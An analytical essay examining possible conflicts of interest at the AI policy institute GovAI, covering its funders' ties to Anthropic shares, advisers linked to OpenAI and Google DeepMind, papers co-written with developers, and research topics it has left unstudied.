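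Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he led the development of Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026. So when GovAI's Williams and Freund assessed that policy, they were judging the work of a co-founder of their employer's main funder. Their reasons for coming to view it more favorably make sense without any outside influence, but a reader would want to know about the connection.

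Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 could make such links much more common. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. GovAI spent about 0.01 per cent of that amount in 2025. Transformer, a news site that Coefficient funds, expected both Coefficient and Longview to receive donations from Anthropic's staff. Most of this money has yet to arrive, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

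Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He said that philanthropy should pay for oversight of AI because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argued that if much of the money for examining AI companies comes from shares in those companies, a crash would reduce that funding just when the companies might be tempted to spend less on safety.

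GovAI said in 2021 that it did not accept funding from private companies. As worded, that excluded funding from Anthropic but not from its employees or from a foundation that owned its shares. METR told Transformer that it also refuses money from AI company executives and from people it works with directly on major risk decisions.

### Advisers, directors and affiliates

When GovAI relaunched outside Oxford with Dafoe as its President, he also led DeepMind's Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team, according to GovAI. Of the other four members of the advisory board, Toner and McCauley were directors of OpenAI, and Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, GovAI's main funder. Ord, the fourth, had no post at a frontier developer or at Open Philanthropy.

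The overlap between GovAI's advisers and AI developers mattered most in July 2023, when GovAI's researchers published a paper proposing rules for frontier developers. At the time, two of GovAI's five advisers were directors of OpenAI, and a third worked at Google DeepMind. The advisory board had no power to block the paper, but its members could still influence what GovAI's staff thought worth doing.

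In November 2023, Toner and McCauley were among the four OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within a week, and Toner and McCauley left the board. In May 2024 they argued in *The Economist* that AI companies could not be relied on to govern themselves. A critic might now suspect them of hostility to OpenAI rather than favouritism towards it.

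Dafoe and Cotra left the board in 2024, when it gained legal authority over GovAI. GovAI thanked both but gave no reason for their departure other than this change. Their departure removed the two most direct conflicts of interest, one involving a developer and the other involving GovAI's main funder. None of the four current directors works for a frontier developer.

The affiliates are a looser group with no formal authority over GovAI. GovAI listed 26 affiliates in late 2026, including two adjunct fellows. Four work at Google DeepMind: Dafoe, Joslyn Barnhart, William Isaac and Andrew Trask. Barnhart was GovAI's applied research lead at the relaunch. Another affiliate, Michael Aird, runs the AI programme at Longview, one of GovAI's funders. No affiliate's entry lists a current job at OpenAI or Anthropic, so the formal ties to AI developers are mainly to Google DeepMind.

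### The objection of 2021

In 2021, a reader commenting on GovAI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum called the plan for Dafoe to co-lead GovAI a severe conflict of interest. Regulation can affect the share price of Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, and GovAI's research agenda included the question of what tools a state could use to take control of AI companies. The reader asked how a DeepMind employee's leadership would influence that part of the agenda. He also claimed that Alphabet had a legal duty to maximise its share price, but later withdrew the claim because his argument did not need it.

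Anderljung agreed that the issue was important and said GovAI had not yet decided how to manage it. He said likely measures included giving no single group out of industry, policy and academia a majority on the board, appointing other leaders besides Dafoe, and having anyone with a clear conflict of interest withdraw from the decision, for instance if GovAI published a ranking of how responsible AI developers were. He added that GovAI had been cautious in its policy work so far and had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation.

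The reader was also dissatisfied with GovAI's assurance that it would refuse donations that might compromise its independence. He replied that such judgements are subjective and that a large gift is tempting, so GovAI should permanently rule out company funding. He suggested requiring the whole board's approval for donors outside effective altruism. This would have exempted GovAI's existing funders, including those with Anthropic shares.

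GovAI published principles on conflicts of interest when it relaunched. Its present board still narrowly meets Anderljung's rule. Ding and Ó hÉigeartaigh are academics, McCauley is a technology entrepreneur, and Toner runs CSET, which is part of a university. Academics have a majority if Toner counts as one.

Recusal is a sensible rule for a ranking, because someone with a conflict of interest can stay out of approving the draft, but it can't help with a study that nobody proposes. Anderljung's point about caution is also no longer convincing, because GovAI's researchers have since argued for new laws on both sides of the Atlantic.

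### Influence without bribery

Regulatory capture is the usual name for what the reader feared. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term only when a policy goes against the public interest and industry helped bring it about. By this definition, a good law that companies lobbied for is not capture.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about how AI companies influence American policy. They sorted the answers into 15 mechanisms.

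| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer discussion towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby legislators, directly or through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence what researchers study, or promote particular researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what information to release and what to withhold | 9 |

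The counts measure what these experts worry about, not how often each method works. None of the experts was interviewed as a representative of the companies.

GovAI makes no rules, so regulatory capture could happen through it only if developers influenced GovAI, GovAI influenced a government, and the resulting policy harmed the public. There is good evidence of contact between developers and GovAI. But GovAI's effect on most laws is hard to demonstrate, so capture through GovAI is also hard to demonstrate.

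Contact with developers could still affect research, even if nobody offers an inducement. A researcher might have to choose between a paper on how developers should write safety policies and one on how they lobby against new laws. Company staff will explain their procedures for the first paper, comment on a draft and perhaps adopt the advice, but they may not return her calls about the second. The paper on safety policies will probably be quicker to write and better informed, and she can point to a company that used it. If her colleagues make the same choice for several years, GovAI will know a great deal about safety policies and little about lobbying.

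Career plans can have a similar effect. A fellow who hopes to work at Google DeepMind has a reason to avoid a project that would embarrass it, even if neither the company nor GovAI applies any pressure. The fellow may not be aware of this influence.

Shared assumptions are harder to detect. Wei and colleagues use the term "cultural capture" for cases where officials trust people they know, look up to, or share a social group with. The same can happen to researchers. GovAI's staff and the safety teams at the big developers often know one another, and many entered the field through effective altruism. If both groups think that extreme risks matter most and that careful companies should stay at the frontier, neither has much reason to question those views.

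### Papers written with developers

GovAI researchers have written papers with employees of AI companies. "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" (2023) had mostly company employees as authors, and "Frontier AI Regulation," a proposal published the same year, had a third of its authors from companies.

These authors had knowledge that outsiders lacked, such as what a developer can learn about a model before training ends. But they were also helping to design rules for their own employers. A joint paper contains what all its main authors can accept, so they may drop demands that one company would find intolerable before anyone outside sees a draft. The regulation paper discussed licences, which could be very costly to a developer. Under the classic theory of regulatory capture, though, established companies welcome licensing because it keeps out new competitors, which was part of Jeremy Howard's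 objection to the paper.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared the opposite, that AI regulation would be weak or would never come. Neither theory fits the new laws in the EU, California and New York very well, since none of them requires a licence and all of them impose duties that companies did not have before.

GovAI has also given some developers feedback on their safety frameworks and hopes to give more. Charity Navigator's *Centre for the Governance of AI Inc* lists GovAI's mission as supporting good decisions by "private and public institutions". Advising companies is therefore part of GovAI's purpose, but it gives GovAI an interest in staying on good terms with them.

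### Critics on several sides

In autumn 2023 The Citizens investigated the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce and called it "riddled with conflicts of interest". They argued that the coming summit would discuss distant catastrophes instead of present harms because of technology companies and effective altruists. One example was the researcher David Krueger, who had received more than $2 million from bodies linked to effective altruism. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support GovAI.

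The Citizens did not mention GovAI, but their argument applies to it at least as well. Their mistake was to infer a motive from a grant. Funders often choose people who already agree with them, so a researcher may have worried about extreme risks before getting the money. The Citizens also asked why the government had not chosen experts with a different outlook, which is a better question because sincere people who all think alike can still give a government one-sided advice.

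Attacks on effective altruism have grown as its supporters have become richer. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Shultz (2026) complained in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the company now employed many new millionaires and billionaires who were effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement.

Other critics think the funders and the groups they support are too gentle with AI companies. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Transformer reported that she accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She has a stake in the matter, but the concern extends beyond her group. Transformer expected Anthropic's staff to give little to groups that want development to stop, and to favour those that work on model evaluations, alignment and "pragmatic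 governance frameworks", a description that closely fits GovAI.

The best defence of these ties is that overseeing AI requires understanding it, and much of the knowledge is inside the companies. Wei and colleagues accept this, and call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical expertise and a clearer view of what companies are doing. GovAI has at least hired someone who has studied the problem, as Wei is now a research scholar there. Wei and Ezell also co-wrote a GovAI paper on AI agents in 2024.

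But access only helps the public if researchers can publish what they learn. GovAI's private advice to developers fails that test.

### Work that developers would not have wanted

Some of GovAI's publications have criticised the companies it is close to. In 2025 Reed, McCaslin and Righetti found important omissions in three developers' reports on their chemical and biological tests. One of the three was Google DeepMind, where four of GovAI's affiliates work. GovAI researchers also criticised the clauses that let companies relax their safeguards when a competitor does.

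GovAI's proposals for new laws are weaker evidence of independence. Bank-style supervision or a British regulator would cost developers money and limit their freedom. But Anthropic wants an agency that can block dangerous models, so strict regulation does not necessarily go against every developer's wishes.

It is harder to find work that went against a funder. The nearest example is Zhang and Dafoe's survey, which did not criticize any donor but found that Americans ranked harm from AI low among global risks. GovAI published this result in full, though it was awkward for donors who wanted the public and governments to take the danger seriously.

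GovAI listed 28 papers and reports and eight shorter pieces for 2025. Judging by their titles, none was mainly about lobbying by AI companies, their market power, or the influence of philanthropists on AI policy. These are significant gaps. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, with industry hiring 85 per cent of them. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, according to Transformer.

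GovAI had only 17 people on its research team at the end of 2025, so it can't study everything. Its risk management team planned to spend much of 2026 on how companies can comply with the new laws in California, New York and the EU, which is useful to regulators as well as companies. But limited staff doesn't explain why the subjects GovAI has left out are ones that its contacts and donors would find uncomfortable.

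The ranking that Anderljung used as an example in 2021 would be a good test. GovAI published a rubric for grading developers' safety frameworks in 2024, but its list for 2025 includes no grades. The Future of Life Institute has graded the companies instead. GovAI could apply its rubric to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, using graders who have never worked for or advised them, and publish the results with the graders' names and funding.
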